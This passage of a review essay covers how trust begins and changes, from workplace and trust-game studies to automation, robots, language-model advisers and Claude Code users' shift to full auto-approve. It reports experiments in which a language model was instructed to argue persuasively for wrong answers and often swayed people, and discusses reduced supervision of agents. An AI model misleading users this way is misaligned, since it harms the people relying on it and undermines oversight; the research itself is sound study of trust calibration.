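| 1 year | −0.30 |
| 25 months | −0.62 |
| 4 years | −0.40 |
| 6 years | −0.26 |

On these figures, a buyer who has known a representative for six years still trusts the supplier slightly less than one who has known a representative for six months. Trust seems to start high, decline and only partly recover, rather than form slowly over time. This would fit the 1998 model, which treats initial trust as a set of tentative assumptions. On that view, a buyer assumes that a new representative will be fair, is disappointed by a late delivery or a hard negotiation, and then learns which promises to count on.

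The early decline just misses statistical significance by the usual standard, though, so trust may have been flat for the first two years. The bend is also uncertain. Gulati and Sytch looked for it only after their original predictions had failed, and they tried many possible dates within a five-year window. Such a search will often find a bend by chance, and the ordinary significance test doesn't account for the number of attempts. Earlier studies also disagree about the timing. French engineering managers told one researcher that they needed one to three years to judge a subcontractor, while Burt and Knez found that trust rose sharply after five years.

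As in the three companies, each person answered only once. Buyers with two years of contact were therefore different people from those with six, and relationships that had broken down were missing from the data. Gulati and Sytch found that trust didn't predict how long relationships had lasted, but they checked this only among relationships that had survived.

Buyers were most consistently trusting when they had a satisfactory alternative supplier. Gulati and Sytch suggested that a supplier has a strong incentive to exploit a customer with no alternative. An employee usually has less choice of supervisor than a carmaker has of suppliers, so an employee's trust in a supervisor may start out weaker than a carmaker's trust in a supplier.

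### Newcomers from their first week

Researchers have to ask the same person more than once to learn whether that person's trust rises or falls, and few had done so. Dirks et al. (2021), writing about new leaders, noted that researchers had identified what predicts trust at particular points in a relationship but had rarely examined how trust reached that level over time.

Van der Werff and Buckley followed 193 trainee accountants who joined the Irish practice of a large international firm on the same day. The firm assigned them to groups of up to thirty within an hour of their arrival. The trainees answered questionnaires in weeks 1, 4, 10 and 12. For example, they rated how willing they were to let group members handle an important issue for them, and to tell group members how they honestly felt about their own work.

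Both kinds of willingness rose over the three months, though not at a constant rate. The same people answered each time, so differences between longer-serving and newer employees can't explain the rise. Departures can't explain much of it either, since 193 of the 198 recruits stayed in the analysis.

This is consistent with the zero correlation between trust and years spent with a leader. If trust in a boss also rises during the first three months and then settles, most surveys of established employees will miss the rise. The finding is also consistent with high initial trust, because trust can rise from 5 to 6 as well as from 2 to 3, and only the second rise starts at or near distrust.

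At the start, trainees who were generally more trusting were more willing to rely on their group and confide in it, but their trust did not grow any faster than other trainees' did.

The firm's induction programme was partly meant to help the trainees get on with each other, and it gave them a detailed timetable of shared activities. Trust might rise less among newcomers who join a busy office one at a time.

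The trainees were also judging their peers. A trainee who tells another trainee that she is struggling risks some embarrassment. Telling a manager may also hurt her next appraisal, so she could think equally well of both people and still confide only in the other trainee.

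## What a high starting level does to models of gradual trust

The trainee accountants' trust rose during their first three months, as incremental-trust models predict. But these models also include claims about how much trust people start with and what they later base it on, and any one of the claims could be wrong even if the others are right.

### Which claims survive

The evidence counts most against the models' claim that trust starts low. Nearly everyone in the investment game sent money to a stranger, and on average the senders whom Ashraf and colleagues questioned expected to get most of it back. Evidence from working life also counts against a low start, but it is weaker because many of the people surveyed already had some experience of those they rated. So trust between strangers doesn't always start at or near zero, but this doesn't show that new colleagues usually start near the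 top of the scale.

The surveys also cast doubt on the claim that trust rises steadily. Employees who have worked for a boss for years trust that boss no more than newer employees do, and the carmakers' buyers may even have lost some trust in the first two years. These results count against a theory in which trust grows simply because time passes. But most incremental theories say that trust grows with good experience, and some bosses and suppliers disappoint. Testing those theories requires knowing how each boss or supplier behaved, which the surveys mostly didn't record.

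The claim that trust comes to depend on behaviour has held up best. Robert, Dennis and Hung found this shift with imaginary teammates, and the survey of three companies showed a similar difference between new and established relationships. *Ethnic discrimination unlearned* adds evidence from a repeated trust game. Participants first rated the trustworthiness of white Dutch and Moroccan men from photographs, then played many rounds with them. In each ethnic group, fair partners repaid trust in 75 per cent of rounds and unfair partners in 25 per cent. Playing the game reduced participants' ethnic bias in whom they trusted, with partners' conduct partly replacing ethnicity as the basis for trust.

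### Replies open to a stage theorist

A stage theorist can reply that the theory is mainly about the basis of trust, not its level. When Lewicki and colleagues compared theories by the level at which trust begins, they listed a level for most theories, such as zero or moderate to high. For the stage models, they instead wrote that trust begins as a calculation, which can draw on the other person's reputation, rewards for good conduct and penalties for cheating. A stage theorist could therefore drop the low start in Lewicki and Bunker's version. The new account manager's incentives might then justify a lot of trust on the first morning.

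Lewicki and colleagues also reviewed a 1998 model by Rousseau, Sitkin, Burt and Camerer, who defined calculation more broadly to include credible information about a person's intentions or competence, so a CV would count. In their model, calculation makes up a shrinking share of trust as the parties deal with each other repeatedly and become attached. Total trust could therefore stay level while its basis changes, as seems to happen with supervisors.

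This reply makes the theory harder to test, because if calculation can support any level of trust, the stage model no longer predicts a low start. The reply also doesn't explain the trust shown in the investment game, where strangers had no incentives and no references.

Calculus-based trust has also been hard to measure. In a study by Lewicki and Stevenson, people reported mostly calculus-based trust in professional contacts and mostly identification-based trust in the person they trusted most, as the theory suggests. But in later work by McAllister, Lewicki and Chaturvedi, the questions about calculus-based trust didn't form a consistent measure across kinds of relationship, so the researchers dropped that measure and kept the ones for knowledge-based and identification-based trust. The reply therefore relies on the stage with the weakest support.

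A stage theorist can instead question what people mean when they report high trust in a newcomer. In theories that treat trust and distrust as separate, someone who knows nothing about a colleague has little of either. If a questionnaire has only one scale from distrust to trust, she may report her lack of distrust as trust. Kramer's survey measured trust and suspicion separately and found fairly high trust alongside some suspicion, but this is only weak evidence against that interpretation.

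### A starting value and a weight

According to Lewicki and colleagues, researchers who study cooperation games often describe trust as a roughly Bayesian process, in which people start with an estimate and revise it as evidence arrives. This process doesn't determine the starting estimate, so the idea that trust starts at zero is a separate assumption.

An illustration with invented numbers makes this clearer. Treat the manager's trust in the new hire as her estimate of the chance that the new hire will do the next task well. She starts with an estimate s and holds it as firmly as if she had already seen w cases. After n real tasks, k of which went well, her estimate is

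(ws + k) / (w + n).

With s = 0.8 and w = 5, she behaves as if she had seen the new hire do 4 tasks well and 1 badly. One real failure lowers her trust to 4 out of 6, or 0.67. With w = 50, the same failure would lower it only to 40 out of 51, or 0.78.

| Starting estimate | Weight | After one success | After one failure | Successes in a row needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 5 |
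| 0.8 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 35 |

Trust can therefore be both high and fragile, as McKnight, Cummings and Chervany argued. The starting estimate determines how high it is, and the weight determines how well it withstands a failure. The managers in the first two rows would report the same trust in the new hire, and only after a failure would it become clear that one of them held her view much more firmly. In the experiment with Tom, Peter and Jane, the first impression still affected trust after people had seen some behaviour, which would correspond to a moderate weight.

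The example also shows why a rise in trust can be easy to miss. A manager who starts at 0.2 needs 35 successes to reach 0.9, which could take months. One who starts at 0.8 with the same weight needs only five, which might take a week. Both learn in the same way, but most surveys would miss the second manager's rise.

If trust starts at 0.8 with a weight of 5, a failure lowers it by 0.13, while a success raises it by 0.03. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes a similar pattern in earlier research, called the asymmetry principle, in which trust is hard to gain and easy to lose. Some of that asymmetry may come from a high start, which leaves more room to fall than to rise. If trust starts at 0.2 with the same weight, a success raises it by 0.13 and a failure lowers it by 0.03.

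But people also seem to give failures extra weight. In *How Monitoring Influences Trust*, Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018) had pairs of people play a trust game over many rounds. In some rounds, the sender could not see what the receiver did. In two of their experiments, each cooperative response a sender had seen was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of sending money in an unseen round, and each uncooperative response with a fall of 15 to 17 points. Senders with no such experience had a 39 to 48 per cent chance of sending money. Under the updating rule, a success and a failure would have about the same effect if the starting estimate were near one half.

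A good reputation can also protect a trustee when their behaviour gets worse. In *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others*, one partner first returned a lot of money and another returned little, and then both returned a middling share. Participants began investing more in the partner who had been stingy, but they didn't invest less in the one who had been generous. The updating rule would have moved both estimates towards the middle. Perhaps people excuse mediocre behaviour from someone they already think well of, or perhaps the middling returns were still enough to make investing worthwhile.

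### When a high start is right

A starting estimate of 0.8 is accurate if comparable newcomers do comparable tasks well about 80 per cent of the time. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, describes a version of the trust game in which the sender either keeps $10 or passes all of it on. If passed on, the $10 becomes $40, which the receiver either splits evenly or keeps. The sender needs only a 50 per cent chance of an even split to break even, and about 75 per cent of receivers split the money, so trusting a stranger in that game is a good bet.

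The same confidence would have been a mistake in Cox and Deck's harsher game, where most of the trusted partners kept everything. Although both games involve strangers and money, the base rate in one poorly predicts the base rate in the other. A manager should be at least as careful about applying figures from the sales department to a job in accounts.

How much weight a manager should give to a single result depends on how much newcomers differ from each other. Suppose that at one firm every hire does 80 per cent of tasks well. The manager learns nothing about a hire from one failure and should still put the chance of success on the next task at 80 per cent. At another firm, four in five hires do 98 per cent of tasks well and the rest do only 8 per cent well. The average is still 80 per cent, but the manager should put the chance of success on the next task at about 15 per cent after one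 failure and about 96 per cent after one success.

Good records on a thousand past hires therefore don't justify a weight of 1,000. The manager can use them to work out the average and how widely hires vary around it. If hires vary widely, she can reasonably start with high trust and still abandon it after one bad week.

### What a clean probation record can show

Probation is a trial period after which an employer decides whether to keep a new employee. It is better used to identify new employees who differ from the average, which is useful even where the average is high, than to let trust grow from nothing, which high initial trust would make unnecessary.

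A short trial is a good way to detect common mistakes. Someone who gets one task in five wrong has only about a 1 per cent chance of completing twenty tasks without an error. Serious failures, such as leaking a client's file, are usually much rarer, so a clean record is far weaker evidence that they won't happen.

Suppose an employee causes a serious failure in 1 per cent of tasks, and that tasks are independent. The chance of no failures in n tasks is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent when n reaches 299. An employer who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent therefore needs about 300 tasks without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 470. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the employer needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

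A probation period with 60 important tasks falls well short of this. An employee with a 1 per cent failure rate would get through it without a failure 55 per cent of the time. With the same confidence, a clean record over 60 tasks shows only that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent.

High initial trust hardly reduces the number of successes the manager needs to be confident that failures are rare. If her estimate of the success rate starts at 0.8 with a weight of 5, it reaches 0.99 after 95 successes. But under the model's usual distribution over possible failure rates, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the true failure rate is above 1 per cent. She would need 295 successes to bring that chance below 5 per cent, so her favourable start saves her four tasks out of 299. Only much stronger prior evidence, such as a long and relevant record with a previous employer, would save her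 a lot of time.

These figures also assume that someone would notice every failure and that the tasks resemble those the employee will do later. Three hundred calls to the same friendly client aren't independent tests of how the employee handles clients.

### Setting access separately from trust

If a short clean record can't rule out rare disasters, passing probation shouldn't automatically give an employee the power to cause one. Under the calculative rule p > L/(G + L), the manager had to be more than 80 per cent sure of the new hire to hand over the client account, with 1 to gain and 4 to lose. Suppose that giving the new hire permission to delete the customer database would also gain her 1, but a mistake would lose her 999. She would then have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure. If she is 97 per cent sure of the new hire, she should hand over the account but refuse the permission.

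Lewicki and colleagues similarly argue that the proper answer to whether one person trusts another is "to do what?" They also describe a farmer who leaves vegetables on an unattended stand and relies on passers-by to pay. He locks the cash box, bolts it to the stand and puts out only a little produce at a time. He may be right that nearly everyone pays, but a single thief could take a whole box of money. The lock protects him against that thief, and he can leave it on however much his opinion of passers-by improves.

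The rule depends on the loss as well as on trust, so an employer can often extend access by making mistakes less harmful. If a reliable backup cuts the loss from a deletion from 999 to 4, the new hire needs no more trust for the database than for the client account. Without the backup, the employer might wait years for trust to reach 99.9 per cent.

Graduated privilege, which gives a newcomer access in steps, is similarly useful because it limits what can go wrong while the employer is still learning about the newcomer. Blau's advice to start with small favours is still sound for this reason, even if people often trust each other from the start. But each increase in access should depend on evidence relevant to that access. Six months of tidy reports are poor evidence that someone should approve payments alone. For permissions where failures would be rare but very damaging, a lasting safeguard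 such as a second approver is better than a longer wait.

### Supervisors check trusted people less

Alge, Ballinger and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Dependence and Trust on The Decision to Electronically Monitor*, tested how trust affects monitoring. Ninety students each led what they thought was a virtual team of two that had five minutes to gather stock prices, but the experimenter sent all the members' work. One member's data arrived within 90 seconds in a convenient format, and the other's arrived after four minutes in an awkward one.

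After each round, the leaders could pay for a chart of a member's web use (50 cents), a list of the sites visited (75 cents) or a live view of the screen ($1). They chose closer monitoring for the member they trusted less, and the gap widened over three rounds of choices. Leaders also monitored more closely if they had no other way of getting the data, so the stakes affected monitoring separately from trust.

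The experiment lasted an hour, and the less trusted member was doing worse work, so much of the extra checking was sensible. Checking a trusted person less becomes a problem when a supervisor assumes that unchecked work has no mistakes. If a trusted clerk gets one task in ten wrong and such a supervisor checks one task in ten, she sees about one mistake in every hundred tasks and concludes that he is right 99 per cent of the time. Lewicki and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Langfred of self-managing teams, in which high trust made members reluctant to monitor each other. Team performance could suffer when members also had a lot of individual autonomy.

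Close monitoring can also keep trust low. In a 1958 experiment by Lloyd Strickland, described by Schweitzer and colleagues, participants supervised two fictitious workers who did similar tasks, one under closer surveillance than the other. Participants trusted the less closely watched worker more, probably because a supervisor can attribute a watched worker's good conduct to the surveillance. Alge and colleagues studied the reverse effect, that of trust on surveillance. Together, the results suggest a cycle in which a supervisor watches a worker because she doesn't trust him, then gives him no credit for behaving well while she watches.

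Schweitzer and colleagues found that people can also make the opposite mistake. In their first experiment, 80 pairs played at least ten rounds, and in about half of the pairs the receiver knew in advance which rounds the sender would see. Those receivers cooperated in 88 per cent of the visible rounds and 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Senders also knew about this arrangement but hardly adjusted. They sent money in 94 per cent of the visible rounds and 83 per cent of the hidden ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and on average they made no profit in the hidden rounds. The more cooperation they had seen, the more money they sent in the hidden rounds.

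Strickland's participants compared two workers side by side, which may have made the difference in surveillance hard to ignore. A manager with one new employee on probation is more like the senders. The employee knows when the reviews are, so a clean record mostly shows how they behave when watched. Spot checks at unpredictable times give a fairer sample. They may also improve behaviour. In Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment, when the sender saw 40 per cent of rounds, receivers who couldn't tell which ones cooperated in 71 per cent of all rounds, against 61 per cent for receivers who could.

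### Refusing to trust hides honesty

A supervisor who trusts too much can learn from failures if she looks for them, but one who trusts too little may never discover her mistake. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested whether this one-sided feedback makes people cynical. Participants watched short videos of 56 people and decided whether to trust each of them with money. One group never learned what the people in the videos had done. Another learned only about those they had trusted, as usually happens outside the laboratory. A third group learned about everyone.

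According to Jeremy Dean's *The Trust Gap*, a summary of the study, participants expected 52 per cent of the people to share the money, while 80 per cent did. Participants who learned what everyone had done raised their estimate to 71 per cent. Fetchenhauer and colleagues later wrote that the bias vanished in this group, though on Dean's figures it only shrank. The other two groups remained too cynical. Even participants who learned what happened whenever they trusted someone never learned about the honest people they had turned down.

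An expectation of 52 per cent is far above the zero starting point in some incremental theories, but well below how trustworthy these strangers actually were.

In the updating example, a manager who starts at 0.2 and won't hand over a task until she is at least 50 per cent sure will never see a first success. Her estimate will stay at 0.2 however good the new hire is, and she may take the lack of successes as confirmation. Graduated privilege helps here too, provided that the early steps include some real work. When a task is too risky to hand over, such as replying to a client, she can ask the new hire to draft a reply before she writes and sends her own, then compare the two to see how the new hire would have done.

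## First encounters with automated aids and robots

Experiments going back more than twenty years have found high trust in machines at first use, even though a first-time user has fewer reasons to trust a machine than a manager has to trust a new hire. The manager can count on the new hire's conscience, or at least on the new hire's wish to keep the job, and a machine has neither. Many of these experiments measure reliance, or acting on what the machine produces, which is a trusting act rather than a trusting belief.

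### Soldiers hidden in the scenery

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid.

At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why errors might occur. For example, an aid that searches for human outlines will sometimes mistake a tree stump for a person. Someone who knows this can dismiss a false alarm over a stump and still trust the aid when it scans an open field. But the explanation also increased trust in the aids even when that trust was unwarranted.

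Trust may have fallen so easily partly because expectations were high. People who think of a machine as either working or broken would treat one error as decisive, like the manager whose hires were either very good or very bad. An explanation lets them see it instead as a working machine with a known weakness.

*The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) reports a similar result for automated cars. Trust fell after malfunctions and after moments when the driver had to take over, then recovered as the car drove on without errors. Giving drivers clear information beforehand prevented the drop.

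People can distrust a machine after it makes errors and still rely on it too much overall. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, 91 students viewed 226 slides. Some had no help, and the others had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Whatever the aid's reliability, misuse (relying on it too much) was more common than disuse (relying on it too little), with rates of 0.27 and 0.13. These rates cover a whole session, though, so they are weak evidence about the first few slides.

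### A guide robot in a smoky hallway

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged an emergency to see whether people would follow a robot. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For half the participants in the main experiment, it went into the wrong room on the way and circled twice.

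The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had never used that exit, and they could have left by the doorway they had entered through, which had exit signs.

All 26 participants who left the room when the alarm sounded followed the robot, including those who had just watched it get lost. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) adds that two others never left the room and that the researchers excluded two more. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette gave a larger count, in which 37 of 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. The additional 16 people apparently came from smaller follow-up runs, in which 11 followed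 the robot.

In those runs, the experimenters tried harder to discourage people from following the robot. In some, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In others, it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and some people still followed its directions. Only mistakes made during the emergency itself led anyone to question the robot.

Everyone had already followed the robot once, so this was not quite a first encounter. But the participants who had seen it go wrong can't have based their trust on its record. Some said they followed it because of the sign on its side, which may have worked like a job title on a film set. The researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure once people were short of time.

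People may also have followed the robot without trusting it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have sensed that they weren't in real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. In any of these cases, they would have risked much less than the smoke suggested.

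By contrast, Wagner (2016) reports that in earlier on-screen evacuations, a single mistake could make people lose much of their trust in a robot. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, an apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot could each restore trust, but only when it came as people were deciding whether to follow the robot again, not straight after the mistake. Being in a real smoky hallway probably explains some of why people there kept following a robot that had already failed once. A participant standing in front of the robot has to decide quickly, and may find it awkward to walk away.

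### What people bring to a new machine

In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust in automation into dispositional, situational and learned trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, and corresponds to disposition in the 1998 model. Situational trust depends on external factors such as the context and the type of task, according to Pak's (2017) summary of the framework in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*. Situational trust overlaps with institution-based trust, but also includes the risk of the task, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman kept separate from trust.

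Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the system. Some of that knowledge precedes first use, such as the system's reputation or experience with similar products, and some comes from using it. In the 1998 model, trust based on the first kind is categorization, and only trust based on the second is knowledge-based trust. Most people who try a new chatbot have used an older one, so they may have good reason to trust the new one before they have used it. Similarly, a manager may have good reason to trust a new hire from a firm whose former employees have all done well.

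People's general tendency to trust seems to be a weak guide to how much they rely on AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which propensity to trust didn't predict reliance on AI assistance.

Initial trust may depend on the form the machine takes. In a 2020 review of research on trust in AI, Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley found that trust in robots tended to start low and rise with experience. Trust in software, such as virtual assistants and systems embedded in other products, tended to start high and fall.

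A more recent robot experiment fits the review only in part, because trust rose with good experience but didn't start low. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to work with a four-legged robot on tasks like those on a building site, and measured their trust repeatedly with the same 14 questions. Before any contact, trust averaged 65.3 on a 100-point scale. It rose to 76.5 after the robot succeeded at delivering materials and fell to 57.0 after it failed. The robot then displayed a sad face, apologized aloud and asked for another chance, and trust returned to 65.6.

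The failure moved trust by 19.5 points and the success by only 11.2. The updating rule from the previous section can account for this without giving failures extra weight. If the starting score is treated as an estimate of 0.653 held with a weight of 2.1, then

after the success: (2.1 × 0.653 + 1) / 3.1 = 0.765

after the failure: (2.1 × 0.653 + 1) / 4.1 = 0.578.

The weight was chosen to match the rise, but with it the rule also predicts a fall to 57.8, close to the 57.0 that Naderi and colleagues measured. A trust score isn't really a probability, and one successful prediction is a weak test. Still, people who start with fairly high trust and revise it readily could produce these figures without judging machines especially harshly. The rule can't explain why trust rose again after the apology, since the robot had done no further work by then.

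### Distrust of algorithms and of AI in general

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use algorithms, after a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. The paper found that people avoid algorithms "after seeing them err", and that participants who hadn't watched the algorithm make forecasts were much more willing to use it. Algorithm aversion is therefore closer to what happened with the camouflaged soldiers, where trust started high and collapsed, than to low initial trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, note that in other experiments people have trusted computers too much, which researchers call algorithm appreciation.

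Surveys offer better evidence of low initial trust. In a 2025 survey of people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, fewer than half of respondents said they were willing to trust AI systems, though about two thirds used AI regularly.

These answers needn't contradict each other. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot is right 70 per cent of the time. By the calculative rule, she should take its advice on a restaurant if she would gain 1 from a good meal and lose 1 from a bad one, because she needs to be only 50 per cent sure. She should not take its advice on a drug dose if she would gain 1 from a correct answer and lose 99 from a mistake, because then she needs to be 99 per cent sure. She could use the chatbot to choose a restaurant every evening and still truthfully say in a survey that she isn't willing to trust AI, especially if the question makes her think of hospitals.

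Stated trust can also change while behaviour stays the same. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, concluded from earlier research that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched the claims in a language model's answers to evidence in research papers. People who used it for a writing task trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. Only 26 people took part, so the study could have missed a moderate change. Limited time may also explain the result, because people who doubt a paragraph need time to rewrite it.

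### A language model as a new adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments that followed people from their first conversation with an AI adviser through several more. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in some experiments but not in others.

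The fourth experiment, with American adults recruited online, compared GPT-5 with other participants who had the same instructions to persuade. Everyone learned the correct answers as they went. The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer when it contradicted their own.

| Adviser | First conversation | Fifth, after always arguing for the right answer | Fifth, after being right half the time |
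|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 83% | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 50% | 51% | 45% |

Participants were initially about 89 per cent confident in their answers. Under the researchers' formula, people that confident would switch answers by chance only 5 or 6 per cent of the time. Participants relied on the language model barely more when it had a perfect record, and considerably less when its record was mixed. Jones and colleagues concluded that trust in language models "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained".

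The figure of 83 per cent is somewhat inflated because the adviser was arguing for the true answer in about 80 per cent of these first conversations but only half of the last ones, and true answers tend to be easier to defend. In the condition where half of the first answers were true, people adopted the language model's answer 74 per cent of the time. A perfect record increased reliance from that already high level to 90 per cent, although the increase was less clear when the researchers used all the first conversations and adjusted for truth.

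Errors reduced people's reliance on the model only if they found out about them. In the second experiment, 128 students were not told the correct answers between conversations, and the last question was one they had been unsure about. They adopted the model's answer 90 per cent of the time if it had been right in the first four conversations and 89 per cent if it had been wrong in all four. The third experiment used questions that students had answered correctly and confidently, and randomly assigned whether they were told the correct answers. Among students who were told, the model persuaded 67 per cent to give up the right answer if it had been right before, and 21 per cent if it had been wrong. Among those who were not told, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

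Students without feedback still noticed some falsehoods. In the early conversations of both experiments, they were less likely to accept false claims than true ones. But this didn't make them rely less on the model later. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure that the model was wrong.

### Trusting the adviser or finding the argument convincing

Someone who changes her answer after five minutes of discussion may have been persuaded by the argument, whatever she thought of the adviser. The third experiment allows an estimate of how much the argument contributed, because some students saw no argument, only a message stating that "the LLM Assistant" gave a certain answer as correct. When this first hint contradicted their own answer, about 30 per cent switched.

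That is well above chance, so the students put some trust in an AI system they had never used. But it is less than half the rate at which people switched after a first conversation, so the argument probably accounted for much of the reliance at first use. This also complicates the comparison with human advisers, because GPT-5 wrote messages about four times as long as theirs and used mathematics in 59 per cent of conversations, against 13 per cent for people. Nobody tested a bare hint from a human stranger, which might have swayed people just as much as one from an AI.

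Jones and colleagues also found a gap between what people said about an adviser and what they did. In the first experiment, students who had learned that the model was wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 per cent adopted its answer to the fifth question. They knew little about that question, however, and around 40 per cent would have switched by chance. On questions where students were confident, an adviser with the same record persuaded only 21 per cent.

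The participants earned nothing for correct answers. Someone with money at stake might check an unfamiliar adviser more carefully, or defer to it more readily because it seems better at physics. The experiments also lasted a single session and used only two models.

### Whether trust in language models rises or falls

Other recent studies measured self-reported trust over longer or more varied use, and their results differ. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49.3 per cent of students trusted GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, more after first using it in a lecture, and 16.9 per cent trusted it less. After extended use, increases and decreases in trust were more evenly balanced.

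*Authorship Drift* (2026) found that when people wrote with a language model, trust rose mainly among those who began with less of it and stayed stable among those who began with more. Some of this would happen even if nobody learned anything about the model. A person who gives the top rating can't raise it, and someone who gives an unusually low rating once will often give a more typical one the next time.

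*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) studied lay users' trust in an AI model over 15 cases and found that it declined. The decline was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for whether users had been shown the model's limitations. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how false statements by language models had affected their trust. Trust was unchanged for 49 per cent, slightly lower for 20 per cent and much lower for 31 per cent. Some of the unchanged group were not surprised by errors because they had been sceptical from the start.

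Most of these differences could come from people's starting points and what they see during use. A student in a programming lecture mostly sees Copilot produce code that looks right, whereas someone asked about false statements is thinking about errors. The Copilot results fit an incremental-trust model better than Jones and colleagues' results do, but a rise in trust after first use doesn't show that trust began near zero.

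### Competence without goodwill

High initial trust in machines resembles high initial trust in people, but the experiments measure different things. The investment game tests trust in a stranger's integrity and goodwill. The students looking for camouflaged soldiers had no reason to suspect the automated aid of deceiving them, so they had to judge only whether it could find the soldiers.

Goodwill is hard to attribute to a machine, because software doesn't wish anyone well in the ordinary sense. Kammerlohr and Paradice (2023), in *Interpersonal and Technology-Based Trust Research*, distinguish relying on a technology to work as expected from trusting the people behind it to act professionally and competently. On this view, a user who worries about a shopping assistant's motives is worried about the company that runs it. Even if the assistant knows every product in the shop, it may not recommend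 the one that suits her best.

People seem to think mainly about competence when they decide whether to use AI. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in a conversational AI's competence was the only dimension of trust that significantly predicted reliance on it. The link was barely significant, so a larger study might find that other dimensions matter too. But if people do mostly judge competence, their high initial trust in AI is mostly trust in its ability, and a good record of correct answers wouldn't establish whether its motives are good.

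The students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment had trouble telling whether the model's errors were honest or deliberate. After learning that it had been wrong four times in a row, they rated the chance that it had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7 and the chance that it had instructions to mislead them at 5.9. It did have such instructions, and it could have answered the questions correctly without them. An employer who finds a mistake in a clerk's accounts has to make the same distinction to decide whether to retrain the clerk for misunderstanding the figures or dismiss him for stealing.

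## How new users supervise a coding agent

Laboratory studies of first use usually last about an hour, and participants have little to lose. Companies that sell AI agents can observe people using them for their own work over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, a coding agent built on the company's Claude models, to show how supervision changes as people gain experience.

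### What Claude Code does and when it asks

A user asks Claude Code to do something, such as fix a bug in a login page. The agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. Anthropic calls this stretch of work a turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found about four turns in a typical session and an average of about ten actions per turn.

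By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it changes a file or runs a command. For example, it may show the user a command that would delete a folder of old test results, and wait for the user to allow or refuse it. Some users let particular commands run without a prompt, and others turn on full auto-approve, which removes manual approval.

A user who turns on full auto-approve acts trustingly and gives the model access. That choice doesn't show what the user believes about the model or how much damage the model could do on that computer.

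### What changes with experience

Anthropic measured experience by the number of sessions on an account, and included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

The study came out on 18 February 2026, so these accounts were at most five months old. Reaching 750 sessions in that time takes about five every day, so the experienced users are also very heavy users.

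The newer users also include people with some experience. At four turns a session and ten actions a turn, someone with 49 sessions has seen Claude Code take roughly 2,000 actions. That person's trust is no longer initial trust as the term is used for colleagues, so the 20 per cent is only a rough guide to how people behave at first use.

The auto-approve figures are also percentages of sessions, not of people. The 20 per cent could mean that one newer user in five always uses auto-approve, or that every newer user uses it in one session out of five.

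### Growing trust or a high start

Anthropic described the rise in auto-approval as gradual, "suggesting a steady accumulation of trust". An incremental-trust model predicts such a gradual rise if most of the agent's work goes well. Records from Anthropic's own staff are also consistent with this model. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

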